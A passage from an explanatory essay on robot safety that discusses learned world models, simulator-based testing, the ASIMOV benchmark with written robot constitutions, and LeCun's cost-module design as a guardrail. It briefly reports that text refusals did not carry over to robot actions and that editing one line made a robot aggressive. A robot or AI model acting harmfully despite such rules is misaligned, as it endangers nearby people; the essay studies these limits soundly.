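Between 1 and 2 m/s, the line is never wrong by more than about 6 cm, so tests on walkers would show little error. But if somebody runs towards the hole at 4 m/s and notices it 3 m ahead, the line predicts that she will stop in 2.5 m, so the robot does not intervene. She needs 4 m to stop and falls in.

V-JEPA 2's success with robot arms is evidence that learned models can carry over to new tasks, but it doesn't show how far, since moving objects on a table resembles much of what people film. Results from language models give some reason for caution. Wong and colleagues tested a language model on tug-of-war problems, which were widely published, and on canoe-racing problems, which they invented for the study and which had almost the same causal structure. The model's judgments differed more from people's on the canoe problems. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar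 setting may be the reason, and cite earlier work on how fragile the world models inside language models can be.

For biathlons, by contrast, the language model and the full system fit people's judgments about equally well, so unfamiliarity to the participants may also have played a part. The safest conclusion for a robot is that accuracy on familiar cases doesn't establish accuracy on rare ones, such as accidents. Even on a grid of nine cells, the learned world model that Waldner's group used for pushing a cube made position errors large enough to break a law it was supposed to obey.

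A designer can respond by collecting more recordings of runners, covered holes and people in harnesses. This may well work, but she is again listing the situations that matter, this time as training examples.

### Learned predictions in robot safety

Robot makers also use learned simulators for testing. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) use Google's video generator Veo to simulate a world for testing the programs that control Google's robots. These tests happen before the robot has to act, so unlike a consequence engine's simulations, they aren't limited to half a second per decision, and nobody gets hurt if the robot makes a mistake. The testers still have to choose which scenes to try. If none of the scenes contains a hole covered with cardboard, the robot could pass every test and still let someone fall through such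 a cover. A convincing video of the cardboard holding firm would be worse, because it would falsely reassure the testers that the cover was safe.

The testers would also need a way to judge which predicted outcomes are harmful. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) addresses this problem by introducing ASIMOV, a large benchmark for *semantic safety*, which concerns dangers other than collisions that depend on what things are and what they are for. According to the paper, roboticists in 2009 dismissed Asimov's laws because nobody knew how to program rules written in English. Engineers can now put a set of such rules, which the paper calls a constitution, directly into an AI model's instructions.

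The researchers had programs write and then amend constitutions. Amending raised one constitution's agreement with the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%, a useful gain, but the model still gave the wrong answer in almost one case in five. Even a high score would not be enough, because in the earlier robot-arm experiments, refusals in text did not carry over to action. For the problem of relevance, the benchmark's main advantage is its breadth. A language model may contain the information that hotplates burn, that cardboard bends and that a harness suggests a climber, whereas the NAO's layer had information about only one table. Whether the model uses the right fact at the right moment depends on its training, on the wording of the rules and on which cases the benchmark's makers thought to include.

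Yann LeCun's proposed design for autonomous machines combines prediction and judgment in one system and closely resembles a consequence engine. LeCun (2023), then at Meta, lists its modules in lecture slides. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts future states, a cost module computes "discomfort", and an actor searches for the best sequence of actions. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, this is the sequence with the lowest estimated future cost, and the actor carries out its first action. Winfield's robots also predicted outcomes, scored them and chose actions, but engineers wrote their simulators by hand.

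The cost can act as a guardrail. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post about the design, describes its "intrinsic cost" as a formula that assigns a number to each state of the world and that training cannot change. If the formula gives a high cost to states in which someone is hurt, the actor will avoid plans that it expects to lead there. The machine can't learn to disregard harm to people, as it might if it had learned the rule for itself. But a person can still edit the formula, just as Vanderelst and Winfield made their shell-game robot aggressive by changing one line of code.

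LeCun's design would also search more efficiently than the e-puck, which tried 30 points on a grid. Because the cost is a smooth function, the machine can calculate which small change to a plan would reduce it most. How much this helps depends on the function's shape. For example, the slope of the NAO's safety score is 10q(1 − q), where q is the score. At 25 cm from the dangerous table, where q is 0.5, the slope is 2.5 per metre, which clearly directs the robot away from the table. At 2 m it is about 0.00000025, which gives the robot almost no guidance. This is fine because 2 m is already safe. Small adjustments can improve a path around the hole, but they are less useful for discovering that the robot could call out instead, because no smooth series of steps leads from blocking someone's path to warning her.

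A fixed cost function also requires measurable inputs. The NAO's layer calculated its score from a distance in metres, but the hidden state of a learned world model is a long list of numbers, none of which is labelled as the distance from the hole or a person's refusal. Engineers can train detectors to extract such facts, as Waldner's group did for the cube's position, but they have to decide which detectors to train, and no detector can recover a fact the world model has lost.

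LeCun's slides include one more module, the *configurator*, which sets up all the others for the task at hand. In the hole scene, the configurator would set perception to look for ropes and covers, and the world model to simulate them. Giving this job to a module does not explain how the module would do it. The configurator would have to identify ropes as relevant before the rest of the system had looked for one.
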